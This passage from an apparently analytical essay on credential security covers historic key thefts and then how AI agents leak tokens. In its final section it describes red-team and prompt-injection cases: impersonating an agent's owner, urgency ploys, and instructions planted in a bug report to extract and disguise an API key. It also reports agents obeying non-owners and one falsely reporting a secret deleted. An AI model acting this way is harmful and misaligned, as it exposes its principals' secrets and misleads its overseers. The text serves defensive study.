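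The secret had lasted 14 years, which probably benefited the manufacturer more than its customers. Cryptographers could not point out the faults before transport operators installed the readers. By Shannon's reasoning, the designers should have chosen a key length that would be safe once the method was known. NXP says it has sold more than 10 billion chips and 150 million reader modules across the MIFARE range, so a change of method can involve a large number of devices.

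NXP released a hardened version of the MIFARE Classic that still worked with existing readers, but researchers published an attack on it in 2015. Compatibility saved operators an expensive replacement but kept the old cipher in use. Other MIFARE cards use AES and Triple DES, whose designs are public. A better cipher stops an eavesdropper from recovering the key, but does not by itself prevent someone from relaying messages between a distant card and a reader.

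### Replay and other recurring faults

A replay attack is the reuse of a genuine message by someone who has intercepted it. The attacker may not even be able to read the message, as long as the verifier accepts it a second time. Suppose that a verifier chooses each challenge at random from 2^b possibilities, and that an eavesdropper has recorded the responses to *m* different ones. The chance that he can answer the next challenge is

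R = m / 2^b

An analogue phone in effect faced the same challenge every time (b = 0), so one recording was enough. With 16-bit challenges, 1,000 recordings would give the eavesdropper a 1.5% chance per attempt, so he would need about 66 attempts on average, if the verifier allowed that many. With 128-bit challenges, even a trillion recordings would give him practically no chance. The Erstling's daily code falls between these extremes, since an impostor could replay a response only until the code changed.

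Fresh challenges do little against an interceptor who has the key, or who wants something other than to impersonate the sender.

| Scheme | Would fresh challenges have stopped the interceptor? |
|---|---|
| Mary's cipher | No. Phelippes could have enciphered the right answer. |
| SOE radio checks | Only if the captured operator had given a wrong answer and London had acted on it. |
| Aircraft transponders | No. Any reply gave away the aircraft's position. |
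| Analogue phones | Yes, if the phone had calculated its answer from a secret key. |
| MIFARE Classic | No. It already used them, but its cipher was too weak. |

The transponders needed to authenticate whoever was querying them. One-way authentication is a common fault because designers usually focus on the party requesting access and forget that the other party could be an impostor. If the buyer's agent sends its token to any service that claims to be the wholesaler, a thief can get the token by making that claim. Signing a fresh challenge is safer, but an agent that responds to everybody may still reveal which company it works for and when it is active, so it should check the service's identity before responding.

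SOE's mistake could also recur with AI agents. An order might arrive without a valid signature because of a software update or a network failure, and the wholesaler's agent might have been told not to delay good customers. If a language model decides whether to accept the order, it could believe a note saying that the signing service is down, much as London accepted poor reception as an explanation. The wholesaler can avoid this by having ordinary software reject every unsigned order before the model reads it. This will turn away some genuine orders, so the signing system has to be reliable enough that staff don't switch the check off. The German anti-aircraft crews stopped believing their IFF system because it failed so often.

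### Cases missing from the record

These cases do not show how often interception succeeds. Hagen objected that Grimes could study only conspiracies that had failed, and the same problem applies here. Historians rarely study a scheme that works for thirty years and then goes out of use. Codebreakers using computers recently read more than fifty enciphered documents in the French national library, which turned out to be letters Mary wrote between 1578 and 1584. If Walsingham's office never broke that cipher, the cipher's success went unnoticed for over 400 years. However, an informer in the French embassy had apparently leaked copies of some of the letters, so the cipher did not keep them all secret.

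Successful interceptors also have good reason to keep their success secret. Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 3)* recounts that in July 1942, a few months after the Englandspiel began, an MI5 officer reported that his organisation controlled all the active German spy networks in Britain. The British were running much the same kind of deception as Giskes. The public read about it in 1972, when John Masterman, who had helped run it, published his account. An official history in 1990 repeated that the British radio service had found no uncontrolled agents, a claim Coldspur thinks was taken on faith. The doubt is reasonable, because the service's files would not include a radio it never detected.

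American records on Vietnam stayed closed for almost as long. Nearly 29 years after the air battle of 1972, Harmer and Anderegg had to ask the National Security Agency to declassify several documents about it for their study.

The record omits schemes that held, which makes interception look more successful than it was, and successful interceptions that stayed secret, which makes it look less successful. Nobody knows which effect is larger. Secrecy also distorts the figures for how long interceptions went unnoticed, because the longest-running cases may still be unknown. The 14-year figure for MIFARE Classic measures the time until researchers published the cipher, and a criminal who worked it out earlier would have had no reason to publish it.

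## Keys lost by the organisations that issue, store or discuss them

A SIM card's challenge-response protocol protects its key from eavesdroppers, but somebody has to put the key on the card and send a copy to the phone company. During that process the key is ordinary business data, and a thief can steal it without breaking a cipher or going near a phone. In many of the best-known credential thefts since 2010, thieves similarly took a working secret from an organisation that was entitled to hold it.

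### Keys and tokens sent in correspondence

In February 2015 the news site The Intercept published documents from Edward Snowden about a joint operation by the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, against SIM card makers. A main target was Gemalto, a Dutch-registered company that made about two billion cards a year. Card makers sent phone companies files listing the keys for each batch of cards, sometimes by e-mail or file transfer with weak encryption or none. The agencies searched the correspondence for these files. In one two-week period in 2010 they searched the e-mails of 130 people and obtained nearly 8,000 keys. In another they searched six accounts and obtained 85,000.

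This is about 60 keys per person in the first search and 14,000 per account in the second. The survival formula counts holders, but a few people who handle the files can affect whether the keys stay secret more than all the other holders combined. An agency that has a card's key can also decrypt calls it recorded earlier. Listening leaves no trace, so neither the customer nor the phone company would notice.

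Gemalto replied within a week. It said it had detected sophisticated attacks in 2010 and 2011, including e-mails sent to a customer in its name, and that GCHQ and the NSA had probably carried out an operation against it. But it denied that they could have stolen keys on a large scale. It said the intruders had reached only its office networks, which did not hold the keys, and that by 2010 it was already using a secure transfer system with most customers. It also said it had never sold cards to four of the twelve operators named in the documents, including a Somali one that accounted for 300,000 of the reported keys.

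These are good reasons to doubt that all the keys came from Gemalto, but the agencies could still have taken keys from other card makers or from the phone companies. Gemalto also said that stolen keys would be useful only on second-generation networks. Security researchers disputed this, because later cards also derive their temporary encryption keys from a permanent secret. The public learned of the operation about five years after it began, and nobody has independently established how many keys the agencies took. A phone company can replace a customer's key only by sending out a new card.

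Okta, a US company that runs sign-in services for other organisations, lost session tokens through its support desk in 2023. A session token is a bearer token that a website gives a browser after the user signs in. Naked Security's *Microsoft hit by Storm season* (2023) compares it to a boarding card, which an airline issues after checking a passport. Okta's support staff asked customers for recordings of their browser traffic to diagnose faults, and a recording contained the session token unless the customer removed it first.

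An intruder had access to Okta's support system from 28 September to 17 October 2023. Okta reported that the intruder could open files from 134 customers and used tokens from those files to take over the sessions of five of them. It traced the break-in to an employee who had signed in to a personal Google account on a work laptop. That Google account contained the saved password for a service account that could read the support files.

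Customers noticed the intrusion before Okta did. The password manager company 1Password reported suspicious activity on 29 September, and the security company BeyondTrust on 2 October. Okta's investigators at first searched the wrong log entries, because the intruder had opened the files through a different page from the one staff normally used. They found the intruder after BeyondTrust gave them an IP address on 13 October. Okta then disabled the service account and cancelled the tokens. It first said that the incident affected fewer than 1% of its customers, but in late November it added that the intruder had also downloaded the names and e-mail addresses of nearly all users of the support system.

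Cancelling a session token takes seconds, but somebody has to know that it leaked. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and one of the five customers, replaced the credentials it thought were exposed but overlooked one token and three service accounts that it believed were unused. In November intruders used them to get into Cloudflare's internal documentation and source code. Cloudflare shut the intruders out about ten days later and replaced more than 5,000 credentials.

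### Keys lost by issuers

RSA, then a division of the storage company EMC, sold SecurID tokens, small devices that display a new code every minute. Each device contains a secret number, the seed *s*, and calculates

code = H(s, t)

where *t* is the time. The customer's server repeats the calculation with its own copy of the seed. An eavesdropper who copies a code can use it for a minute at most, but anyone with the seed can calculate every future code. RSA also kept copies of the seeds it had supplied.

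In March 2011 intruders entered RSA's network through a spreadsheet attached to an e-mail. RSA's staff spotted the intruders while they were still copying data, but too late to stop them. When the company announced the theft on 17 March, it said the stolen information would not allow a direct attack on its customers but could make SecurID, its login device, less effective. In June, after somebody had used the information in an attack on the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, RSA offered many customers replacements. About 40 million SecurID devices were in use, and RSA's parent company, EMC, set aside $66 million for the costs.

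RSA did not say publicly at the time that it had lost seeds. In 2021, after their ten-year confidentiality agreements had ended, former employees told Wired that the intruders had taken the seeds from a server that was supposed to be disconnected from the internet. RSA's reassurance in March was partly right, because a thief also needed the user's PIN and had to work out which seed belonged to which user. But the seed was the part customers had paid RSA to keep secret. If each device had generated its own private key and released only the public key, RSA would have had no copies to lose.

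An issuer of certificates is in this safer position because it doesn't need its customers' private keys. But a thief who controls the issuer's own signing key can create a false certificate for anyone. DigiNotar, a Dutch company whose certificates all major browsers accepted, lost control of its issuing system in 2011. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, found that an intruder first entered on 17 June and began issuing false certificates on 10 July. It counted 531 of them, including one for google.com.

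DigiNotar kept its signing keys in hardware modules designed not to release them. The intruder didn't need to extract the keys, because he could make the connected servers sign whatever he wanted. Such modules prevent copying, but they can't verify that a signing request is genuine.

DigiNotar discovered the break-in on 19 July and cancelled the false certificates it knew about, but missed the one for google.com. It did not tell the public. Somebody used the google.com certificate to intercept the traffic of Google users, and Fox-IT linked around 300,000 internet addresses to it, nearly all in Iran. The deception was exposed in late August, when an Iranian user of Google's Chrome browser asked in a public forum why he was seeing a warning. Chrome showed the warning because DigiNotar was not on its built-in list of the issuers that Google used.

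Browser makers then stopped accepting all DigiNotar certificates, because its logs were damaged and nobody could rule out more fraudulent ones. Its genuine customers could get new certificates elsewhere, but many Dutch government services depended on the old ones. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands at the government's request to give these services time to switch. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September.

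Google had never been DigiNotar's customer, but any issuer that browsers accept can vouch for any website. A website's safety therefore depends on all of these issuers, however carefully its owner chooses one. If browsers accepted 100 issuers, and each had an independent 0.1% chance of losing control in a year, the survival formula would give about a 9.5% chance that at least one would lose control.

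Microsoft's sign-in service for consumer accounts uses private keys to sign the tokens that let people into their e-mail. A hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, and links to China, obtained one of these keys and used it to forge tokens in 2023. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a fault in Microsoft's software let the forged tokens open company and government mailboxes as well.

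Naked Security reported Microsoft's early figure of about 25 affected organisations. In its 2024 report, the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts that examined major incidents, counted 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. The US State Department discovered the intrusion in mid-June 2023, about a month after it began, through a rule its staff had written to detect unusual mailbox access. The rule relied on detailed logs that Microsoft then provided only to customers who paid extra.

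The Board found that Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. Microsoft replaced these keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after the process caused a large outage. It had not yet automated the process, and it had no alarm to alert staff that an old key was still in use. The Board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. This seems fair even though nobody knows how the group got the key, because a stolen copy would not have worked in 2023 if Microsoft had retired the key on schedule and stopped accepting it.

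How and when the group took the key remains unknown. In September 2023 Microsoft suggested that a system crash in 2021 had saved the key in a diagnostic file, and that staff had then moved the file to a less protected network, where the group could reach it through an engineer's account. In March 2024 Microsoft corrected this explanation, saying it had not found a diagnostic file containing the key. The Board criticised Microsoft for waiting months to make the correction after the company had come to doubt its explanation.

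Microsoft's repair was much easier than RSA's. It cancelled the key and corrected the software within about two weeks. As Naked Security noted, both faults lay in Microsoft's own systems, so customers had nothing to install. Naked Security also considered Microsoft's list of victims complete, because its investigators could recognise the forged tokens. That is plausible for the attack they were looking for, but they did not know when the group obtained the key, so they could hardly rule out earlier uses that the surviving logs did not cover.

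### A secret built into every device

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) encrypts video sent between devices, such as a disc player and a television, to stop people from copying films. Intel designed it and licensed it to manufacturers through a subsidiary. A player has to recognise any licensed television without an internet connection, including models made after the player was.

In the first version, the issuer keeps a secret table *M* of 40 × 40 numbers, arranged symmetrically. Every device has a public list *v* of 40 zeros and ones and a set of 40 private keys, which the issuer calculates as u = Mv. When devices A and B meet, they exchange their public lists, and each combines the other's list with its own private keys. Since M is symmetric,

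v_B · u_A = v_B · M v_A = v_A · M v_B = v_A · u_B

and both arrive at the same number without having sent it. Only devices whose keys come from M can do this.

The scheme gives each device its own keys, as Housley and colleagues would advise, but every set is a simple sum of entries from the same table, M. In 2001 Scott Crosby and four colleagues showed that the keys of about 40 devices were enough to reconstruct M. The issuer was in effect distributing its master key in pieces to owners who could take their devices apart and had no reason to protect the film industry's secret.

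In September 2010 somebody anonymously published the table, and Intel confirmed within days that it was genuine. Nobody has established whether it came from an insider or from a calculation like the one Crosby's group had described, so HDCP may be an exception among these cases, a scheme that somebody broke. It is also not known how long the publisher had the table before releasing it.

HDCP's designers had planned for leaks from single devices. Film discs can carry a list of cancelled devices, which players then refuse to serve. But anyone with the table M can create as many valid new devices as they like, so its leak made the list useless. The issuer could not replace M without cutting off every television and player already sold. Intel pointed out that a pirate would still need to build hardware to use M, and threatened legal action against anyone who did. A later version of HDCP uses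 standard public-key encryption, but older devices kept their old keys.

### Tokens held by intermediaries

Companies often give outside services credentials to work on their data. Drift was an AI chat agent that businesses placed on their websites to answer potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, stored tokens that let Drift read and update each business's records in Salesforce, a widely used customer database. In August 2025 thieves used these tokens to copy records from more than 700 organisations over about ten days.

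Investigators hired by Salesloft found that the thieves had access to its account on GitHub, a service for storing program code, between March and June. From there, the thieves reached Drift's systems and took the tokens. Salesloft has not explained how they got into the GitHub account. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August, so businesses had to reconnect Drift with new ones, and Salesloft later took Drift offline. Meanwhile, the thieves had searched the copied records for passwords and keys that people had pasted into support requests. Cloudflare found 104 of its tokens in its stolen records and replaced them all.

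Kolhe (2026), in *Identity and Authorization*, blames tokens that stayed active for months after anyone needed them, because nobody rechecked the authorisation after issuing them. Kolhe works on Okta's products for securing agents, so he has a commercial interest in this explanation, which is only partly convincing. Some victims had stopped using Drift, and an expired token would have prevented the theft of their data. But many others still used Drift and needed a valid token. Okta also used the connection, and said the thieves tried to get in but failed because its Salesforce account accepted requests only from approved internet addresses.

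In October 2026 intruders stole credentials from ConnectWise, which sells software to managed service providers, the outside firms that run computer systems for small and medium-sized businesses. Its Cloud Backup service, formerly SkyKick, copies e-mails, files and chats from a client's Microsoft 365 tenant, the part of Microsoft's cloud that belongs to that client. Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026) explains that after an administrator at each client approves the backup application once, it can read and write data without anybody signing in. The application uses the same credential for every client, so anyone who has that credential can enter every tenant that has approved the application.

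On 15 October an intruder used it for two hours and 21 minutes, trying tenants in a fixed order a few seconds apart. At one attempt every four seconds, the intruder could have tried about 2,100 tenants. The security company Huntress, which monitors many such businesses, confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162. It later found nearly 1,000 with sign-in attempts from the same address, more than 300 of them successful.

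Microsoft reported a larger figure of more than 2,250 tenants, but accounts differ on whether the intruders gained access to them or only tried to. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) quotes Microsoft as saying that the intruders attempted to sign in to that many. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) states that the theft "enabled access to" more than 2,250. Microsoft's wording is safer because the company investigated the sign-ins and has not said how many succeeded. At least some attempts failed. iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026) describes a separate wave against 16 tenants in fields such as national security and trade, which failed because most of them did not use ConnectWise.

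According to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*, the intruders reached a peak of 2,900 attempts a minute in an earlier attempt to guess passwords. They made more than 151,000 guesses against 327 accounts at eight organisations, and all of them failed. With the stolen credentials, they made just over 200 sign-ins in a little under four minutes, a far lower rate. Some reports instead give 2,900 a minute as the rate at which they tried the tenants.

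Microsoft attributes the attack to Storm-0940, which it describes as aligned with the Chinese state, and ConnectWise has said this appears correct. CNA's *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says* notes that Beijing regularly denies such activity. The group used ARTEX, a system of AI agents for security testing that can search for weaknesses and act on them with little human help. ARTEX probably saved the group time on reconnaissance. But Huntress thought the fixed order of the sweep pointed to a script working through a list, and any competent programmer could have written such a script years ago.

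The intruders' actions after signing in caused more lasting trouble. In one tenant, a second ConnectWise application gave itself the most powerful role, global administrator, and within about five minutes added new credentials to two other trusted applications, one of which belonged to Huntress. The new credentials were valid until 2028, so the intruders could have used them to return after ConnectWise cancelled its own. Huntress found and removed the one on its application. Help Net Security reports that ConnectWise applications also gave themselves administrator roles in roughly 50 other organisations, but Huntress suspects that this was the company's normal automation, which would make an intruder doing the same thing harder to spot.

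Accounts differ on whether ConnectWise first noticed something on 15 or 16 October. According to ITPro's *ConnectWise breach*, the company shut down Cloud Backup at 5 a.m. UTC on 17 October, about 47 hours after the sweep began, and suspended two related services about eight hours later. ConnectWise warned that the shutdown would not reverse changes already made inside a tenant. It also could not inspect customers' tenants for such changes, so customers and their service providers had to check for themselves.

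In *ConnectWise CTO*, Kovar (2026) interviewed ConnectWise's technology chief, David Raissipour, about the repair. ConnectWise replaced all its service keys and registered a new application with Microsoft. This took some extra days because the old application was in SkyKick's name and Microsoft wanted to confirm ConnectWise's identity. The service returned on 28 October, but each customer had to approve the new application first. More than 2,300 service providers had been without it. Raissipour also said the company now required a second authentication factor on every account, including a few test accounts that had lacked one. He did not say that the intruders had used these accounts, and ConnectWise has not explained how they stole the credentials. It has found no sign that they opened the stored backups.

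### How issuers and intermediaries concentrate risk

The number of people who held a secret says little about how much damage its loss did.

| Case | Who held the secret | What one loss exposed | Could the holders get new keys? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIM keys (Gemalto disputes a large theft) | Card makers and phone companies | Reportedly 85,000 keys from six e-mail accounts | Yes, with a new card |
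| Okta | The support desk | Files from 134 customers, sessions of five | Yes, at once, if they knew which had leaked |
| RSA | The issuer and its customers | Potentially up to 40 million devices | Yes, with a new device |
| DigiNotar | The issuer | Any website; 531 known false certificates | Yes, from another issuer |
| Microsoft | The issuer | Potentially any mailbox on the service; 22 organisations known | Yes, with no action by customers |
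| HDCP | The issuer and, in pieces, every device | Every device using the first version | No |
| Drift | An intermediary | More than 700 organisations | Yes, by reconnecting |
| ConnectWise | An intermediary | Every tenant that had approved the application; over 300 successful sign-ins seen | Yes, but customers also had to find planted credentials |

A company that uses an intermediary may still be making a sensible choice. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 small businesses each have a 2% chance of losing a credential in a year if they store it themselves, while a specialist that holds all 1,000 has a 1% chance of losing all of them. The businesses would lose an average of 20 credentials a year, and the specialist 10. But the specialist's losses would all come in about one year in 100, when all 1,000 businesses would need help at the same time from the same few experts.

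The comparison also assumes that the specialist's risk stays at 1% as it gains customers. A thief who would spend $100 to break into one business might spend $100,000 to reach 1,000 of them through one intermediary. So whether concentration is safer depends on whether the intermediary's defences improve faster than its appeal to thieves grows. We can't tell from these cases, because nobody has counted the intermediaries that thieves attacked without success, though many of ConnectWise's customers were too small to run their own security team.

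Most companies also use more than one intermediary. If a company uses 20, and each has an independent 1% chance of a loss in a given year, the chance of at least one loss that year is 18%. The company can lower this figure by disconnecting services it no longer uses, but it can't disconnect the issuers its customers' browsers accept. The same arithmetic applies to AI agents, which often need access to e-mail, calendars, files and payment services. It also applies to platforms that store credentials for many agents, such as Moltbook, a social network for agents.

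Drift used a separate token for each customer, where ConnectWise had used a single credential, but thieves still took the tokens of more than 700 organisations because Salesloft kept them within reach of the same intruder. Separate tokens did let each customer set its own conditions, as Okta had done with its list of addresses. A similar rule might have stopped many of the ConnectWise sign-ins, which came from a commercial hosting company instead of the Microsoft cloud addresses that the application normally used. But Eurasia Review's *The Global Cloud Has A Revocation Problem* points out that Microsoft's conditional access policies for software identities do not cover applications that an outside supplier runs for many customers. An administrator who had restricted where employees could sign in from might wrongly have assumed that the same policy applied to the backup service.

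## How AI agents disclose the credentials they hold

Most of the thieves in the previous cases had to break into a server or a mailbox. If an AI agent holds the credential, a thief may only have to send the agent a message. The buyer's agent reads catalogues from strangers, answers e-mail and writes notes for its next session. Its token for account 0417 can leak through any of these activities, sometimes when nobody is trying to steal it.

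### The path of a credential

If the company writes the token in the agent's configuration file, anyone who can open the file can copy the token, and this usually includes the agent. OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running personal AI agents, can store secrets in an unencrypted configuration file that the agent can read (Kirk and Daly, *Phishing the agent*, 2026). Developers also publish such files by accident. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts more than 24,000 secrets leaked in a year through the set-up of MCP, a standard way to connect models to tools.

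The file is rarely the only copy of a secret. GitGuardian examined data that the Shai-Hulud 2 malware had collected from 6,943 machines and found each working secret in about eight places on the same machine. An owner who deletes one copy therefore still has about seven others to find. An intruder on the machine can read all the copies, so they don't count as independent holders in the survival formula.

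When the agent starts work, the software around it copies instructions and notes into the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next action. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenClaw copies a set of files into the context on every turn. If one of those files contains the token, the company that runs the model receives it with every request, and the token is still in the context when the agent opens a stranger's e-mail.

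A credential can also enter an agent's context without anyone giving it to the agent. GitGuardian found that 28% of incidents began outside code repositories, in workplace tools such as Slack and Jira. An agent that searches those tools for a delivery date may also retrieve a database password.

When an agent calls a tool to place an order, the service receives whatever the agent puts in the request. If the agent puts its token in the wrong field or sends it to the wrong address, the recipient gets a working copy of the token.

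The software usually also records what the agent did. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks its user for permission before it runs a command. If the user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", the program saves the exact command, including any password in it, to a settings file in the project folder, according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*. Colleagues who share the folder can read that file. In a public project, the log of an automated run can be open to anybody.

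Many agents also keep notes from one session to the next. OpenClaw prompts its agents to save important information before it shortens a long context, and an agent can easily judge a working token to be important. Radware's *The New .env*, a security company's scan of about 100,000 agent instruction files in public repositories, describes agents that had copied API keys into their memory files. If someone removes a token from the configuration file but not from the notes, the agent will read it again in its next session.

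Finally, the buyer's agent may ask another agent to track a delivery, sending it the token so that it can log in. The second agent has its own context, logs and memory file, so the token is copied again, this time into places somebody else controls. Whoever carries the message may also be able to read it. Kirk and Daly saw an OpenClaw agent ask its user for a password over a Telegram bot, a channel without end-to-end encryption. Sending the password would have exposed it to Telegram and to anyone else with access to the chat.

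### Why a model is a poor keeper of secrets

The company could instruct the agent never to reveal the token, but no mechanism enforces that instruction. It is text in the model's context, and the model's response also depends on everything else there, including any reasons a stranger gives for making an exception. An operating system that protects a file, by contrast, will refuse to open it for the wrong account, whatever reason the person gives.

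Shapira and colleagues regard prompt injection as a structural feature of these systems rather than a fixable bug, because a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data. For the same reason, an agent cannot be sure who its owner is. OpenClaw's instructions name the owner, but the model has no way to check whether a message sent in the owner's name is genuine. Kirk and Daly cite a similar view from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security advice, that it is unclear whether a foolproof defence against prompt injection exists.

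Training does make models refuse more often. One agent in the study by Shapira and colleagues resisted more than 14 variations of a message with fake administrator commands in it. But refusing 14 times in a row is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an attack that works up to 19% of the time, even if each attempt counts as an independent trial. And an attacker with a program can afford many attempts. Suppose that a model refuses 99% of requests for the token, and that the requests are independent. The chance that at least one of 200 requests succeeds is

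1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87

A model that refuses 99 times out of 100 would look safe in a short test, but an attacker can try many times. A model that has refused one version of a request may refuse similar ones too, so calculating the chance of a leak as if each attempt were independent probably gives too high a figure for an attacker who repeats the same request, and about the right one for an attacker who varies it.

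An operator can add an ordinary program that searches outgoing messages for the token and blocks any match. This catches exact copies, which are probably the most common kind of accidental leak. It is weaker against an attacker, who can get the model to rewrite the token in more ways than the program can list.

### Tests on OpenClaw agents

Shapira and colleagues gave six OpenClaw agents e-mail accounts, storage and access to the chat service Discord, and invited 20 researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with published weights, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The team wanted to find out which failures could happen in realistic conditions and did not estimate how often they would. Most of the private material that leaked was e-mail and personal data, but an agent has to protect any service key it holds by the same means.

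In one test, a researcher with no authority over an agent accused it of breaching his privacy, said that time was running out and asked for a list of e-mails. The agent sent him records of 124 messages, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine. Another agent refused to give the researcher the Social Security number in an e-mail, but when he asked for the whole e-mail, it sent him that number and a bank account number. The refusal seems to have depended on how he worded the request. An agent that won't reveal its token might likewise forward the configuration file that contains it.

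One researcher e-mailed an agent a made-up password to keep secret. The agent did not reveal the password but mentioned in public that it had a secret. When she asked it to delete the e-mail, it had no tool to do so and eventually, with her approval, wiped its mail set-up instead. It then reported that the secret was gone, although its owner could still see the e-mail on the mail provider's website. An operator who tells an agent to delete a leaked credential should therefore check the files directly.

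The researchers also tested how an agent recognises its owner. One of them changed his Discord display name to the owner's. In the channel where he had already made suspicious requests, the agent noticed that his permanent user ID was different and refused. He then opened a new private channel under the same name, where the agent did not have the earlier conversation, and it accepted him as the owner. On his instructions, the agent deleted its own memory and configuration files and gave him administrative access. It had treated the display name, which is only an identifier, as proof of identity. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's instructions, which would help on Discord but not on a service without such IDs.

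Kirk and Daly saw an agent lose its caution in a similar way in a test at Okta, where they work. They assumed that an attacker had taken over a user's Telegram account and could write to the user's agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent agreed that a login token should not appear in the chat and displayed it on the computer's screen instead. After a restart, the agent no longer had that exchange in its context, and it sent a screenshot showing the token to the chat. In both tests, the agent's suspicion existed only as text in its context, so an attacker who could start a new conversation could remove it.

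Another of Okta's tests involved no attacker. Kirk and Daly built a website for a fictitious pie business with an ordinary inquiry form and told an OpenClaw agent to fill it in. The agent entered all its stored credentials in the e-mail field, including passwords, API keys and a GitHub access token. The agent ran on dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model designed to work without the usual safety restrictions, so the result is weak evidence about leading commercial models. It does show that a perfect defence against prompt injection would not stop every leak.

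The Claude models in Okta's tests often recognised risky requests, but they didn't always act on this in time. One agent, asked for a token that gave lasting access to a test Gmail account, posted it in the Telegram chat and immediately warned that this was unsafe and that the user should revoke it. Kirk and Daly describe single trials and don't say how often each outcome occurred. They recommend controlling what agents can access, and Okta sells products for this, but the tests by Shapira's group support much the same advice.

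A message that fools one copy of a model will not necessarily fool the rest. A researcher asked two agents with the same owner, both running on Claude Opus 4.6, to move a file. One refused and the other complied. When they later exchanged summaries of their work, the first warned the second that the request looked like an attempt at manipulation. This variation helps a company whose agents each have their own key, but if fifty agents share one token, it helps a thief, who can put the same request to all fifty and needs only one to agree.

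### A key for the asking

In March 2026, an agent run by a researcher at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gave an attacker the key to its model provider. According to METR (2026), the researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server behind a Google sign-in page. The researcher had used an AI model to write the app from plain-language descriptions, and a fault in the app silently switched off the sign-in check, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. The attacker found the server and asked an agent for the key.

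Over the next three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model time. The provider had given METR the credits for free, so METR lost no money, but no bill alerted it to the misuse. Keys of this kind had no spending limit either. METR's staff were also used to huge amounts of model use and many meaningless error messages, because its own evaluations often cause both.

With the sign-in check off, the attacker could write to the agent where its user would, and the agent had no other way to tell them apart. This was not prompt injection in the strict sense, since nobody hid instructions in a document. The agent's answer may only have saved the attacker some time, because he also gave himself permanent access to the server, which would probably have let him find the key in a file.

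METR had separated its keys by sensitivity. The researcher had no access to unreleased models, and the stolen key worked only for publicly available ones. METR cancelled the researcher's access, replaced every credential on the server and later added spending alerts where it could.

### Instructions planted in a bug report

In June 2026 Microsoft described a flaw in the Claude Code GitHub Action that could have let an outsider take a key without reaching the agent's server. Software teams use the Action to run Claude automatically when, for instance, somebody reports a bug. Anyone can file a report in a public project, and Claude reads it while the program running Claude holds the team's Anthropic key and perhaps other credentials. Microsoft's researchers had already seen people plant instructions in public projects that used AI tools from several companies. Some of the instructions were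 in comments that are hidden from people viewing the web page but still reach the model.

Anthropic had partly guarded against this danger. When outsiders could trigger the Action, it could run Claude's commands in an isolated process with the credentials removed. But Claude's file-reading tool ran in the main process, which still contained them. In a lab test, Microsoft planted text that led Claude to read the Anthropic key with this tool and write it out in a slightly altered form. The text got past Claude's training by presenting the task as a compliance review, and the alteration kept GitHub's scanner, which masks strings that look like known keys, from recognising the key. An attacker could then have obtained the key through a public comment, a log or a request to their own website, depending on how a team had set up the Action.

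Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May by blocking the file-reading tool from those files. The fix closed this route but would not help with another tool that had the same gap. Microsoft therefore also recommends the "Rule of Two", which Meta proposed in 2025. Under this rule, an agent should never combine input from strangers, access to secrets, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. The buyer's agent breaks the rule because it reads suppliers' catalogues, holds the token and places orders. It can't do its job without reading catalogues and placing orders, so the token is the obvious thing to remove.

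### Moltbook and OpenCode

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, gave each agent a token for posting and sending messages. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how the company's researchers obtained these tokens in January 2026 within minutes of looking. The website's code contained a database key. Such a key is safe to publish if the database has rules about who may see which records, but Moltbook, whose founder said he had not written any of its code himself, had no such rules, so anyone could read and change the whole database.

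The Moltbook leak exposed 1.5 million tokens, which belonged to the agents of about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 tokens per owner. Anyone who stole a token could post and send messages as the agent it belonged to. The agents did nothing to cause this part of the leak. Moltbook had stored the tokens in readable form, although it needed only a hash of each to check them.

The same database held 4,060 private conversations, which hashing would not have protected. Some contained working keys to other services, including OpenAI keys in plain text, so Moltbook's mistake also put accounts at unconnected companies at risk. Wiz does not say how many keys it saw, and it describes them in one place as shared between agents and in another as shared by users. A person could easily post as an agent on Moltbook, so it is hard to know how many of the keys were sent by an AI model's own decision.

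Moltbook closed the holes about three hours after Wiz first contacted it. It first stopped outsiders from reading the tokens, but they could still edit posts for over an hour after that. The ability to edit posts can be worse than a token leak, because thousands of agents read the posts and an attacker could have put instructions in them.

A company can avoid some of these leaks by storing keys with a service that uses them on the agent's behalf, but the keys can then be stolen from the service. OpenCode, which makes a widely used open-source coding agent, has a separate product called OpenCode Console. It stores a team's keys to AI models so that members can use the models without seeing the keys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*. On 16 October 2026, intruders got into an old Console system that the company was about to shut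 down, and may have taken the keys saved there.

OpenCode said the breach affected 1.4% of Console users. Clubic's *OpenCode piraté, des clés API exposées et des utilisateurs facturés* points out that OpenCode did not say how many people or keys this meant, or how the intruders got in. Clubic also reports that three users found charges of about $450, more than $700 and $1,700 for requests they had not made. Removing a key from the Console did not help these users, because the key stayed valid until they cancelled it with the AI company that had issued it.

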